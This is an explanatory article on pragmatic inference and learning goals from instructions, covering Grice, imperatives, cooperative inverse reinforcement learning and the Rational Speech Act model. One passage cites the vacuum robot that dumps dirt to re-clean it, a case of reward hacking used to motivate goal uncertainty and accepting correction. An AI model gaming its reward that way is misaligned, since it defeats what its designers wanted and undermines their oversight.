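# Pragmatic inference and the reliability of learning what people want from their instructions

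## Treating an instruction as evidence of what a person wants

Pragmatic inference is the reasoning a hearer uses to work out what a speaker means by their words, and instructions depend heavily on it. Suppose a dinner table holds a grilled trout and a fish pie, and a guest says "pass the fish". Both dishes are fish, so passing either one would comply with the words. Most people would pass the trout, roughly because someone who wanted the pie would have said "the pie". The helper has to guess why the guest chose the word "fish", and from that what the guest wants to eat.

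Some researchers want AI assistants to treat a person's instruction as evidence about their goal, and to reason backwards from the words to that goal. To do this, an assistant needs a speaker model, which is the probability it assigns to each thing a person might say, given what they want to convey. If the speaker model is wrong, the assistant can misjudge the goal even when it identifies every word correctly.

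### Grice's account of what hearers assume

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of this reasoning in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He observed that conversations are usually cooperative efforts with a purpose that both sides accept, so a hearer can presume that the speaker is contributing what that purpose requires at that point. Grice called this the Cooperative Principle and sorted the more specific maxims under it into four groups. The quantity maxims are to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, though Grice had doubts about the second half. The quality maxims are not to say what one believes to be false or lacks evidence for. The only relation maxim is "Be relevant". The manner maxims, which concern how speakers put things, are to avoid obscurity and ambiguity and to be brief and orderly.

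The maxims matter mainly for what a hearer can conclude from them. In one of Grice's examples, A asks how a mutual friend is getting on in a job at a bank, and B answers that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. The last remark is irrelevant unless B thinks the friend might be dishonest, so A concludes that B thinks so. Grice called this an implicature, something a speaker conveys without saying it. The hearer has no reason to think the speaker has stopped cooperating, and the speaker could not be cooperating without believing some second thing beyond what was said. The speaker knows that the hearer can see this and has done nothing to block the inference, so the speaker has conveyed the second thing too. Because the inference depends on presuming that the speaker is cooperating, a speaker can cancel it with a few extra words, as in "pass the fish,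 either one".

Most implicatures are more ordinary than the banker's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example of "Could you close the door?", which is phrased as a question. Hearers normally respond by closing the door.

Grice also listed ways in which speakers fail to follow the maxims. They may quietly break one, which can mislead, or openly decline to cooperate. Two maxims may also clash, as when someone who is asked where a friend lives answers "somewhere in the South of France" because they don't know the town and won't invent one. A hearer who gets a vague answer has to decide which of these happened. Grice accepted that the list of possible explanations may be endless, in which case the implicature is indeterminate too.

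In the essay, Grice wrote the maxims as if people talked only to exchange information, and admitted that this was too narrow, since people also talk to direct what others do. He then gave parallels from practical help. A person mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Someone mixing a cake does not expect an oven cloth yet, though it may be welcome later. Grice also asked why anyone should expect speakers to follow the maxims. His "dull" answer was that people learn the habit as children and keep it. He hoped to show that the habit is also rational, but was unsure whether anyone could. The difference between habit and rationality matters to a designer, because a model of how a rational speaker would talk may not describe how people do talk.

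### What a command reveals

A command is harder to treat as evidence than a statement, because it makes no claim for a trusting hearer to believe. Vranas (2010), in *Imperatives, Logic of*, reports widespread though not universal agreement that what a command expresses cannot be true or false. A command has conditions of satisfaction instead. "Go" is satisfied if the addressee goes and violated if the addressee stays. On Vranas's account, "If it rains, run" is neither satisfied nor violated on a dry day. A helper can satisfy a command without pleasing the person who gave it.

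Still, a command reveals a good deal about what the speaker wants. Condoravdi and Lauer (2012), in *Imperatives*, break an order such as "Leave!" into its content (the addressee leaves), a signal that the speaker wants this to happen, and a push on the addressee to bring it about. The signal of desire is hard to disown, as "Call him at home! I don't want you to" sounds incoherent. Replying "You are lying, you don't want one" makes no sense after "Give me an aspirin!", but is merely rude after "I want you to give me an aspirin".

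An imperative sentence doesn't always show what the speaker wants. People also use imperatives to give permission ("Okay, go out and play"), make offers ("Have a cookie") and give directions. Someone who tells a stranger in Palo Alto how to get to San Francisco by saying "Take the train that leaves from over there" has no stake in the trip. In all three cases the goal, if there is one, belongs to the hearer. *Intentions and Information in Discourse*, a 1994 paper on how computers might follow a conversation, allows for such exceptions. Under its rule of "Sincere Ordering", someone who orders a thing normally wants it, but other information can override this default.

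"Pass the fish" is strong evidence that the guest wants the trout passed, but much weaker evidence of why. The guest presumably wants to eat it, but might want to offer it to a neighbour or get it away from the cat. An assistant would need to know the purpose to do anything more than pass the dish.

### Bayes' rule and the speaker model

An interpreter can use Bayes' rule to infer a person's goal from their words. The interpreter starts with a probability for each possible goal, called the prior. It multiplies each prior by the probability, given by the speaker model, that a person with that goal would have said those words. Then it rescales the results to add up to one. These new probabilities are called the posterior.

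Suppose that before the guest speaks, the helper at the table thinks the guest is equally likely to want either dish. Guests who want the trout say "the fish" six times in ten and "the trout" otherwise. Guests who want the pie say "the fish" one time in ten and "the pie" otherwise. On hearing "the fish", the helper computes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for the trout and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the pie. The probability that the guest wants the trout is therefore 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86%.

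Now keep the words and the prior and change only the speaker.

| Speaker | Says "the fish" when wanting trout | Says "the fish" when wanting pie | Posterior for trout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest who sees both dishes | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% |
| Guest who has noticed only the dish they want | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Family member for whom "the fish" has always meant the Friday pie | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18% |

An assistant that uses the first row's model with the family will be 86% sure of the trout when the pie is right 82% of the time. Its prior and arithmetic are sound, so the error comes from the model. If the family member says "the fish" again, and the assistant counts this as a fresh choice of words, its confidence in the trout rises to 97%. An assistant that used the second row's model would also be wrong about the family, but it would be only 50% sure of the trout and so have a reason to ask.

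The numbers in the table are stipulated. The Rational Speech Act model, the standard formal model in this area, instead derives such numbers from an assumption about how speakers choose their words.

### Assistance games

For goals richer than a choice between two dishes, researchers use a reward function, a numerical statement of how good each outcome is for the person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game, of a kind now called an assistance game, in which a robot does not know the human's reward function. The human and the robot both receive the same reward, which that function determines. A starting situation and a reward function are first drawn at random. The human sees which function was drawn, while the robot knows only the prior probabilities. At each step both players see the situation, act, observe each other's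 action and collect the shared reward. The rules don't require the human to teach or the robot to learn, but both have an incentive to do so because the robot's ignorance lowers the reward they share.

An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, also infers a reward function from behaviour, but it assumes that people act as if no robot were there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show what this assumption leaves out with an example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and only the person knows it. The person first makes two items, in any mix. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

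A person with θ = 0.51 barely prefers paperclips. If they thought only of their own two items, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. Suppose the robot expects people to act this way and starts with every value of θ equally likely. From two paperclips, it can infer only that θ is above 0.5. It uses the average of the remaining values, 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 45.9 to this person. If the person had made one of each, the robot would have inferred that θ was 0.5 and made 50 of each, worth 50. The person would have lost 0.02 at the start and gained about 4 later. So people who know that a robot is learning from them have reason to choose actions partly for what those actions convey. An instruction is an extreme case because it does nearly nothing except convey information.

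The usual argument for making a machine unsure of its goal is that a fixed goal may be slightly wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". They also use an example that the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published in 2010, in which a vacuum-cleaning robot is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt. Its best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, endlessly. A robot with that reward function as its fixed goal has no reason to reconsider, but one that treats the reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted can give some weight to the possibility that the designer wanted a clean floor. It also has a reason to ask, watch and accept correction, which can include letting a person turn it off in a related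 model called the off-switch game.

Hadfield-Menell has been cautious about how much this approach achieves. In an interview with the podcast AXRP while finishing his doctorate at Berkeley, he said the main attraction of assistance games was that they offer a way to think about AI without presupposing an obvious and measurable goal. He called them "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He said that building the systems of the time as solutions to an assistance game would not, on its own, meaningfully reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, because the available methods could not track uncertainty about goals well enough. He also noted that although the best strategy for both players can be calculated, designers cannot choose how people behave, which depends on their biology, training and upbringing. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*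 (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve these games that also removes the need to assume a perfectly rational human. The robot still needs a model of how the person acts, since otherwise it cannot tell which goals an action is evidence for.

### Three ways to take an instruction

An assistant can follow an instruction without treating it as evidence of what the person wants. Suppose a host says "don't serve the pie until Anna arrives", and Anna then phones to say she isn't coming. A helper who follows the instruction literally never serves the pie. A helper who treats it as evidence infers that the host wanted Anna to have a hot slice, sees that this no longer matters, and serves the pie. A helper who treats it as a binding rule may understand the host's purpose and still hold the pie back until the host says otherwise.

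Philosophers of law and ethics have argued for decades over whether an instruction can give the hearer new reasons to act or only provides information. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, quoted in *A Few Words on Authority*, described the reasons that authorities give as "content independent and peremptory". They hold whatever the order requires, and they cut off the hearer's own deliberation. Even a request may do more than inform. In *Giving Practical Reasons*, Enoch (2011) imagines asking you to read a mediocre draft on a topic that doesn't interest you, which gives you a reason to read it that you didn't have before. He calls this robust reason-giving and distinguishes it from pointing out an existing reason and from triggering one. Triggering happens when a new fact brings a standing reason into play, such as the need to keep enough money for the rent (an example from Jotwell, a journal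 of legal reviews). In *What Makes Requests Normative*, Weltman instead defends an "epistemic account", on which a request creates no reasons and only reveals information that bears on what the hearer should do.

An assistant that treats requests purely as evidence loses nothing if Weltman is right. But if Enoch is right, it could have complete information about a person's goals and still leave out something that matters, which is that the person asked. A designer could try to add this to the reward function as a preference for being obeyed, but following instructions would then be one more goal for the assistant to weigh against the rest, rather than a rule.

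Someone who treats instructions as rules still needs pragmatic inference to work out which dish "the fish" refers to. But they need to know only what the instruction means. The helper who serves the pie has also guessed the instruction's purpose, and has gone against the host's words because of that guess. Treating an instruction as evidence is therefore the most vulnerable of the three readings to a mistaken model of the speaker.

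Any model for learning from behaviour assumes something about why the person acted. In this literature, a "literal" assistant assumes the person acts only to do the task, not to inform the assistant. It still treats behaviour as evidence, unlike the helper who leaves the pie in the oven. A "pragmatic" assistant assumes the person chose their words or actions in order to inform it. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, compare the two in a game where a person and a robot build one of two Tetris shapes. At one point, a block on the side is the only good move for shape A, while a block on the side and a block on top are equally good for shape B. The person wants A and puts a block on the side. A literal robot that had given A a probability of 0.3 raises it only to 0.46, because people who want B would make the same move half the time. It then completes shape B,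 and no move available to the person could have prevented this. A pragmatic robot infers A at once because, as in the trout and pie examples, it reasons that someone who wanted the other option would have chosen the move that fits only that option.

The pragmatic robot's answer is right only if the person chose the move knowing the robot would learn from it. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge earlier work that found pragmatic robots may be more sensitive to whether this assumption holds. They reply that these robots are at least more responsive to what the person does, even if their model of the person is inaccurate. It is still disputed how far an assistant can trust its reading of an instruction when its model of the speaker is wrong.

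## The standard formal model of how speakers choose their words

The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model assumes that speakers choose words that will inform a listener and take little effort. The psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published it in 2012 with an experiment in which people bet on which of three shapes a speaker meant. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, calls it arguably the most influential probabilistic approach to pragmatics.

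### From literal meaning to pragmatic inference

Suppose a person has four drafts in a folder and tells an assistant "delete none", "delete some" or "delete all". Their wish is the number of drafts they want gone, from 0 to 4, and the assistant at first treats all five wishes as equally likely. Degen works through the same case with a statement about how many of four cookies someone ate. The words of a command have to fit the speaker's wish, and "delete some" fits the wish to lose all four drafts because someone who deletes four has deleted at least one.

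The calculation begins with an imaginary literal listener, who knows what words mean but never asks why the speaker chose them:

L₀(m | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(m) × P(m)

Here m is a wish, u is an utterance, and L₀(m | u) is the probability the literal listener assigns to m after hearing u. ⟦u⟧(m) is 1 if the utterance fits the wish and 0 if it doesn't, and P(m) is the prior. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results need rescaling to add up to one. After "delete some", the literal listener rules out 0 and assigns each of the other four wishes a probability of 1/4, while after "delete all" it rules out every wish except 4.

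Degen calls this listener a dummy component, since nobody claims such people exist. The listener differs from the literal assistant in the Tetris example, which did reason about why the person placed a block.

Next comes the speaker, who picks words by considering what the literal listener would make of them:

U(u; m) = ln L₀(m | u) − C(u)

S₁(u | m) ∝ exp(α × U(u; m))

U is the utility of saying u for a speaker with wish m. The natural logarithm, ln, is 0 when the literal listener would be certain of the right wish, and it falls without limit as the listener's belief in that wish approaches zero. C(u) is the cost of the utterance, such as the effort of saying something long. S₁(u | m) is the probability that a speaker with wish m says u. The exponential function, exp, turns utilities into positive numbers that can be rescaled into probabilities. This rule, called softmax, makes better options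 more likely without always selecting the best one, and the rationality parameter α sets how strong that preference is.

With no costs and α = 1, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so the speaker chooses each phrase with probability proportional to the literal listener's chance of guessing the wish from it. If the speaker wants all four drafts gone, that chance is 1 with "delete all" and 1/4 with "delete some", so the speaker says "delete all" with probability 0.8 and "delete some" with probability 0.2. A speaker who wants one, two or three drafts gone can only say "delete some".

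Finally, a pragmatic listener uses Bayes' rule to reason backwards from the utterance, with S₁ as the speaker model:

L₁(m | u) ∝ S₁(u | m) × P(m)

| Drafts the person wants gone | Literal listener's belief after "delete some" | Probability that the speaker says "delete some" | Pragmatic listener's belief after "delete some" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 5/16 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 5/16 |
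| 3 | 1/4 | 1 | 5/16 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/16 |

So the pragmatic listener still thinks there is a 1 in 16 chance that all the drafts should go. Degen describes an older account in which a hearer either draws the implicature "not all" or doesn't. In RSA, the implicature is a drop in the probability of "all", here from 25% to about 6%.

### When people don't speak as the model predicts

Suppose that people who want all four drafts gone say "delete some" half the time, perhaps because they are speaking loosely or haven't counted the drafts. The probability that someone who says "delete some" wants all four gone is then 0.5 / 3.5, or 1/7. An assistant that uses the RSA speaker will put the probability that the person wants to keep at least one draft at 94%, when it should be 86%. If its designer told it to ask whenever that probability was below 90%, it would fail to ask when it should.

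That error is fairly minor, because the person can delete the remaining drafts later. Errors about "delete all" are worse. The basic RSA speaker never uses words that don't fit the wish, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and multiplying it by any positive α leaves it there. The pragmatic listener therefore treats "delete all" as proof that all four drafts should go. Suppose that one in ten people who want to keep a single draft forget about it and say "delete all", while those who want all four gone say it 80% of the time, as the model predicts. Among people who say "delete all", 0.1 / 0.9, or 11%, want to keep a draft. The assistant gives that possibility a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, whatever the person says next.

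A designer can soften this by replacing the zeros in ⟦u⟧(m) with small positive numbers, but still has to decide how small they should be. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) notes that the equations work just as well with such graded meanings.

### What the modeller has to supply

The figure of 1/16 depends on the alternatives, their costs, the prior, the rationality parameter and the depth of reasoning, none of which RSA determines. The next table varies these one at a time, except in one row, which adds both a phrase and its cost.

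| Change to the example | Belief that all four drafts should go after "delete some" |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| The person could also say "delete some but not all", at no cost | 13% |
| The same, but the longer phrase has a cost of 2 | 7% |
| The person could also say "delete one", "delete two" or "delete three" | 25% |
| α = 2 | 2% |
| One more round of reasoning | 2% |
| 80% prior that all four should go, which the speaker ignores | 52% |
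| The same prior, which the speaker takes into account | 71% |

The model's predictions depend heavily on which alternatives the speaker is assumed to have. If exact numbers take no extra effort to say, a speaker who wants two drafts gone is as likely to avoid "some" as one who wants four gone, so the pragmatic listener learns no more from "some" than the literal listener does. Degen says that RSA is not a theory of alternatives. She counts this as a possible advantage, because researchers can test which set of alternatives best predicts what people do. But an assistant's designer has to choose a set before seeing how a new user talks.

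*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) describes three ways to get alternatives. Researchers can write them by hand, collect them from people in a separate experiment, or generate them with a language model. The paper tests the third method in three case studies and finds that language models reliably generate suitable alternatives. The models were less good at evaluating those alternatives by formal or theoretical measures than by intuitive ones.

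Costs usually reflect how long a phrase is or how rare its words are. They also help with an old difficulty called the symmetry problem. If a hearer concludes from "some" that every stronger alternative is false, they must reject both "all" and "some but not all", which together contradicts "some". Linguists have often responded by restricting which alternatives count. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2015), in *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference*, instead allow both alternatives and give the longer one a higher cost. Speakers then have a reason to avoid "some but not all" even when it is true, so a hearer can infer little from its absence. In the table, a cost of 2 brings the belief most of the way back to its original value.

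A cost can also represent how easily a phrase comes to mind. *(RSA)^2* (2025), which adapts the model to figurative language, proves that giving utterances costs is equivalent to giving them prior probabilities, as long as α stays fixed. If α changes, the equivalence no longer holds. Scontras and colleagues point out that a more rational speaker should try harder to save effort, but has no reason to prefer whatever comes to mind first.

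Researchers sometimes measure the prior by asking people how likely various situations are. They must still decide whether the speaker's imagined literal listener shares that prior. If a user nearly always wants every draft gone, and the speaker assumes the literal listener knows this, then "delete some" is a reasonable way to ask for that, because even a literal listener would probably guess right. The last two rows of the table differ because of this choice. If the listener shares the prior, the model also predicts that the prior changes what people say. *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework* (2022) examines this prediction.

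Scontras and colleagues report that most RSA models use a rationality parameter, α, between 0 and 20, usually chosen to fit the data, and that its value generally has no direct theoretical meaning. In the drafts example, raising α to 10 reduces the belief that all four drafts should go to about one in three million. A designer who picks a high value assumes that users hardly ever choose a word when a more informative one is available.

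Reasoning can also continue past the first pragmatic listener. A second speaker chooses words with that listener in mind, a second listener reasons about the second speaker, and so on. In the drafts example, one extra round has the same effect as doubling α from 1 to 2, as both give 1/52. Someone who saw only the listener's answers could not tell which had changed. Scontras and colleagues report that researchers have had this problem when fitting the model to data. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) infers the number of rounds separately for each person.

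### Listeners who are unsure about the speaker

Extensions of RSA let the listener infer some of these inputs along with the wish:

L₁(m, x | u) ∝ S₁(u | m, x) × P(m) × P(x)

x stands for something about the speaker that the listener doesn't know, and P(x) is the prior over its possible values. The listener looks for the combination of wish and x that best explains the words.

The variable x can represent the meaning of a word. An elephant must weigh far more than a backpack to count as "heavy", and RSA models can infer this threshold together with the object's weight. An assistant told to "delete the old drafts" similarly has to infer how old a draft must be to count as "old".

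Letting the listener be uncertain about what words mean also fixes a failure of the basic model. Bergen and colleagues compare "John can finish the homework" with "John has the ability to finish the homework", which plausibly have the same literal meaning. People usually take the longer sentence to suggest that John won't finish, but Bergen and colleagues prove that basic RSA can never produce this difference. A literal listener treats the two sentences identically, so for the speaker they differ only in effort. The extra effort makes the longer sentence less likely by the same factor whatever the speaker means, and this factor cancels when the listener rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The next speaker therefore faces the same situation, and so on at every depth. If the listener allows for several possible dictionaries, some of which give the two sentences different meanings, the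 speaker and listener have a difference to reason from. "Get the printer to stop" may similarly suggest that pressing the stop button won't work, and an assistant with the basic model would miss this.

The listener may also be unsure what the speaker takes for granted. If someone throws marbles into a pool and a witness says "some of the marbles sank", basic RSA predicts that listeners will go on believing that they all sank, because nearly all marbles do. In experiments by Degen and colleagues, however, people tended to conclude that some had floated. Their "wonky worlds" model explains this by letting listeners suspect that something is unusual and set aside their normal prior. In the drafts example with the user who wants everything gone 80% of the time, suppose the listener also allows a 50% chance that today is unusual, in which case all five wishes are equally likely. After "delete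 some", the listener's belief that all four drafts should go is 35%, compared with 71% without that possibility. Most of the drop comes from allowing for an unusual day at all, since hearing the instruction raises the probability of one only from 50% to 55%.

Third, the assistant may be uncertain about the speaker's goals. Suppose the assistant asks whether to leave the drafts alone, and the person is thinking only about whether to delete any. "Delete some" and "delete all" answer that question equally well, so a person who wants all four deleted will say each half the time. This gives the 1/7 from earlier, so the speaker who seemed to depart from the model may have been answering a different question than the assistant had in mind.

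Goals can also explain exaggeration. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, consider someone who says that an electric kettle cost $1,000. The speaker may be conveying the price or an opinion of it. Hardly any kettle costs that much, so the speaker is probably giving an opinion, and the listener concludes that the speaker paid more than they liked. Other versions of the model add politeness to the speaker's utility, so that "it's an interesting look" can be rational to say about a bad haircut. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) adds norms about what a person may assert, and *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication* (2025) covers speakers who care about what the listener will do as well as what the listener will believe.

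These extensions make the model more flexible, but the modeller has to supply a list of possible values for each x and a prior over them. Degen notes, for instance, that nobody has settled which prior a listener should fall back on in a wonky world. *Looking forward* (2025), an overview of linguistic theory, objects that RSA models tend to have many free parameters, some of which are hard to interpret psychologically. An assistant using such a model can also discover only the kinds of speaker on its list. If the list leaves out families for whom "the fish" means the Friday pie, the assistant will never reach that explanation, however long the conversation.

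### The case for the model

Goodman and Frank argue that RSA succeeds where earlier attempts to formalise Grice's maxims struggled. A list of maxims gives no rule for balancing them when they conflict, and it predicts only the direction of an effect. RSA replaces the list with the single principle that speakers maximise utility, and it also predicts the effect's size. As Scontras and colleagues explain, parts of the equations correspond to the maxims: the requirement that words fit the facts to quality, the literal listener's belief to quantity, and cost to manner. The rationality parameter affects only the last two, which matches the special status that Grice gave to truthfulness.

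With the extensions, researchers have used the same few equations to model vague adjectives, irony and metaphor, as well as exaggeration and "some". In the studies of figurative language that Goodman and Frank review, the models accounted for almost all of the explainable variation in how people interpreted the sentences. A theory that needed a separate rule for each of these uses of language would be less convincing, even if it fitted the data equally well.

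RSA also makes predictions that nobody built into it. If there are n drafts and every number is equally likely, the literal listener who hears "delete some" assigns "all" a probability of 1/n, and the pragmatic listener assigns it 1/n². With ten drafts, those probabilities are 10% and 1%. So "some" should suggest "not all" more strongly when there are more things to delete. The older account predicts no such effect, and Degen wrote in 2023 that, to her knowledge, nobody had tested the effect in detail.

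This is a good argument for RSA as a scientific theory but a weaker one for trusting its numbers with a new user, because researchers often choose the alternatives to suit an experiment and fit the parameters to the results.

### What the recursion optimises

It is natural to suppose that each extra round of reasoning helps the speaker and listener understand each other better. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, prove that this is not always so. They show that the recursion seeks to maximise a different quantity:

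G = H(U | M) + α × E[V]

E[V] is the expected utility, which is the logarithm of the listener's belief in the right wish, minus cost, averaged over all wishes and utterances. H(U | M) is the entropy of the speaker's choice of words given the wish, which measures how random that choice is. Zaslavsky and colleagues interpret randomness as a lack of effort, since picking exactly the right word takes care. On this reading, RSA speakers balance being understood against saving effort, and α sets the relative weight of the two.

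Each step of the recursion raises G or leaves it the same, but a speaker can raise G by becoming more random and therefore harder to understand. Zaslavsky and colleagues simulated a game with three equally likely meanings, three words, no costs and graded word meanings. As the reasoning got deeper, expected utility rose with α = 1.2 and fell with α = 0.9. They prove that the turning point in games like this is exactly α = 1. G is highest when the speaker's words convey nothing if α is below 1, and when communication is perfect if α is above 1. If some words cannot apply to some meanings at all, as in the drafts example, the speaker usually cannot become completely uninformative.

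Many researchers regard α and depth as interchangeable, and in the drafts example one extra round of reasoning did match a higher α. Zaslavsky and colleagues argue that the two play different roles, because α determines the result that successive rounds move towards, while depth determines only how far they get.

They also found that RSA has a bias towards random speech, and proposed a correction based on rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies how to compress messages when some loss is acceptable. Their version makes the speaker favour words it uses often overall. To compare the two, they added a word that applies to everything, such as "friend" in a game about identifying one of three faces. When α is 0.5, the optimal RSA speaker uses all the words about equally, while the corrected speaker says "friend" every time. The corrected speaker seems more like a tired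 person, who might say "just tidy up" rather than pick a command at random.

Existing data did not show which version was better. In an earlier experiment with faces, the predictions of the best RSA model correlated with people's interpretations at 0.98, and those of the best corrected model at 0.97. RSA fit best with one round of reasoning and the corrected version with five. The two models therefore make different predictions about how people choose words but nearly the same predictions about how people interpret them, so an assistant's designer could not choose between the speaker models by checking how well they fit listeners.

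### Scale, speed and limited minds

The first of three main challenges Degen lists for RSA is scale. Most RSA models cover a few meanings and utterances, and someone has to specify in advance what every utterance literally means. That is feasible for four drafts, but nobody could list all the wishes behind "get my inbox ready for the board meeting", or everything else the person might have said. Researchers have made progress by combining RSA with neural networks, for example to describe images or follow spatial instructions. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) presents a system that plans a series of alerts instead of a single utterance, updating its model of the listener's beliefs as it goes.

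The second challenge is that people produce and understand language word by word, whereas most RSA models compare complete utterances. Speakers start talking before they have planned the whole sentence. Someone may say "delete some", look at the folder again, and add "actually, all of them". A model that treats "delete some" as a finished choice will count it as evidence against "all", even though the speaker was still planning the sentence. Degen says work on word-by-word versions has barely begun. She adds that, relatedly, most RSA models don't build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts.

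The third objection is that people have limited memory and attention, while exact Bayesian inference becomes impossibly slow for large problems. RSA's defenders reply that it describes the problem speakers and listeners solve, and makes no claim about the mental steps they take. A low α or a shallow depth can also represent limited ability. This reply answers the objection that nobody does such sums in their head, but an assistant still needs the resulting probabilities to be right.

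Goodman and Frank say that RSA captures the "perhaps optimistic" assumptions that listeners make about speakers, and that how rational speakers actually are is a separate question. They acknowledge a large body of evidence that speakers are egocentric, make errors and have their own habits. RSA could therefore predict very accurately how people interpret "delete some" but mispredict how often they say it when they want everything deleted.

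## Experiments on how listeners interpret words

Psychologists often test the RSA model with a reference game, in which a listener sees a few objects, receives a one-word message and guesses which object the speaker meant. Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the word is "blue". A speaker who meant the blue circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else, but no single word picks out the blue square. So a listener who thinks about the speaker's options should lean towards the blue square.

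RSA predicts that listeners who hear "blue" will only slightly favor the blue square. If the rationality parameter is 1, a speaker who means the blue square says "blue" half the time, and one who means the blue circle says it a third of the time. A listener who starts out thinking the two equally likely should then be 60% sure that the speaker means the blue square. A listener who knows only what "blue" means would be 50% sure, so it takes many participants to tell the two kinds of listener apart.

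### Frank and Goodman's test

Frank and Goodman ran their 2012 experiment online, and each participant played a single round. Some played the speaker and bet on which word they would use for an object. Others played the listener and bet on which object the speaker meant. A third group made the same bet as the listeners, but with a word they couldn't understand. Their bets measured salience, or how likely people think a speaker is to mean each object before they know the word, which Frank and Goodman used as the model's prior. The model's predictions correlated with the listeners' bets at 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match.

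In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) argue that this result is weaker than it looks. In about a third of the items, the word fitted only one object, so anyone who knew the word would get the answer. In about 40%, thinking about the speaker could not help. Only about 17% were like the "blue" example, where such thinking favours one object, and in another 8% it could rule out one object but leave two. In *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, Duff, Mayn and Demberg (2026) put the share that needed this reasoning even lower, at one in twelve. When Frank and Goodman left out the cases where the model predicted 0% or 100%, the correlation fell to 0.87.

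They also didn't compare RSA with a simpler model, the obvious one being RSA's own literal listener with salience as its prior. This is essentially RSA with the rationality parameter set to zero, which keeps the prior and the word meanings but removes the reasoning about the speaker. A high correlation is evidence of pragmatic reasoning only if RSA predicts listeners' responses better than this baseline does.

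Qing and Franke (2015), in *Variations on a Bayesian theme*, repeated the experiment using only scenes where pragmatic reasoning could determine which object the speaker meant. Sikos and colleagues reproduce their results, in which a pragmatic listener should favour a green circle.

| What participants heard | Green circle (pragmatic choice) | Green square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word they couldn't understand (240 people) | 12% | 30% | 58% |
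| "Green" (180 people) | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| "Circle" (180 people) | 35% | 0% | 65% |

When the word was "green", most people chose the green circle, although it was the least salient object. When the word was "circle", nearly two thirds chose the blue circle, which was the most salient. Sikos and colleagues conclude that listeners interpreted the colour word pragmatically but chose the most salient object after the shape word.

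That may underrate the listeners. After both words, they made the pragmatic choice more often than predicted by either a literal listener guided by salience or RSA with a rationality parameter of 1. After "circle", 35% chose the green circle, while the literal listener predicts 17% and RSA 24%. After "green", 64% made the pragmatic choice, while the literal listener predicts 29% and RSA 38%. Alternatively, salience may matter less once people have a word to go on, in which case the salience bets are a poor measure of the prior.

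### Three experiments with a literal baseline

Sikos and colleagues then ran three experiments of their own, again with one round per person. The first had 3,374 participants, including 1,098 listeners, and covered 24 combinations of scene and word. It used boots, mitts, fish and tables in muted colours to make colour stand out less. The second had 1,440 participants, including 960 listeners, and used only scenes where pragmatic reasoning could single out one object. The third had 811 participants, including 405 listeners, and was designed to make people care about the answer. It used a story in which a supervillain had planted a bomb in their city and the message came from a member of the bomb squad.

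| Experiment | Pragmatic choice after a colour word | Pragmatic choice after a shape word | RSA's correlation with listeners | Literal listener's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 46% | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 60% | 45% | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 61% | 37% | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The percentages cover only scenes where pragmatic reasoning could single out one object, and the correlations leave out predictions of 0% and 100%. The literal listener fitted significantly better in the first experiment, and the overall differences in the other two were not significant. In the second experiment, RSA fitted better on colour words (0.40 versus 0.26) but worse on shape words.

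The high correlations in the third experiment came mostly from another kind of scene. In one example, the word was "blue" and the objects were two identical blue boots and a blue mitt. A speaker who meant the mitt could have said "mitt", so pragmatic reasoning favours the boots. In the first experiment, 79% of listeners chose the mitt, presumably because it was the odd one out. RSA predicted this too, but only because the salience prior outweighed its model of the speaker. When Sikos and colleagues gave every object the same prior, RSA's predictions for such scenes correlated with people's choices at −0.99.

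It is unclear why colour words prompted more reasoning than shape words. Sikos and colleagues suggest that listeners expect a noun when someone names an object, so a bare adjective makes them wonder why the speaker chose it. Basic RSA treats the two kinds of word alike, so it cannot explain the difference.

They also raise a problem with online samples. In the first experiment, they excluded about a quarter of their recruits, who said they were not native or fluent English speakers. Many earlier studies, including Frank and Goodman's, had checked only that participants had an American internet address.

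### Whether the game hides what people can do

Defenders of RSA can reply that a single round with an invented partner is a poor test of pragmatic reasoning. Frank and his co-authors conceded in a 2016 paper that the format removes "much (but hopefully not all)" of the context that produces such inferences. But the bomb story did not help, even though participants rated it more engaging than the plain version (88 versus 81 out of 100).

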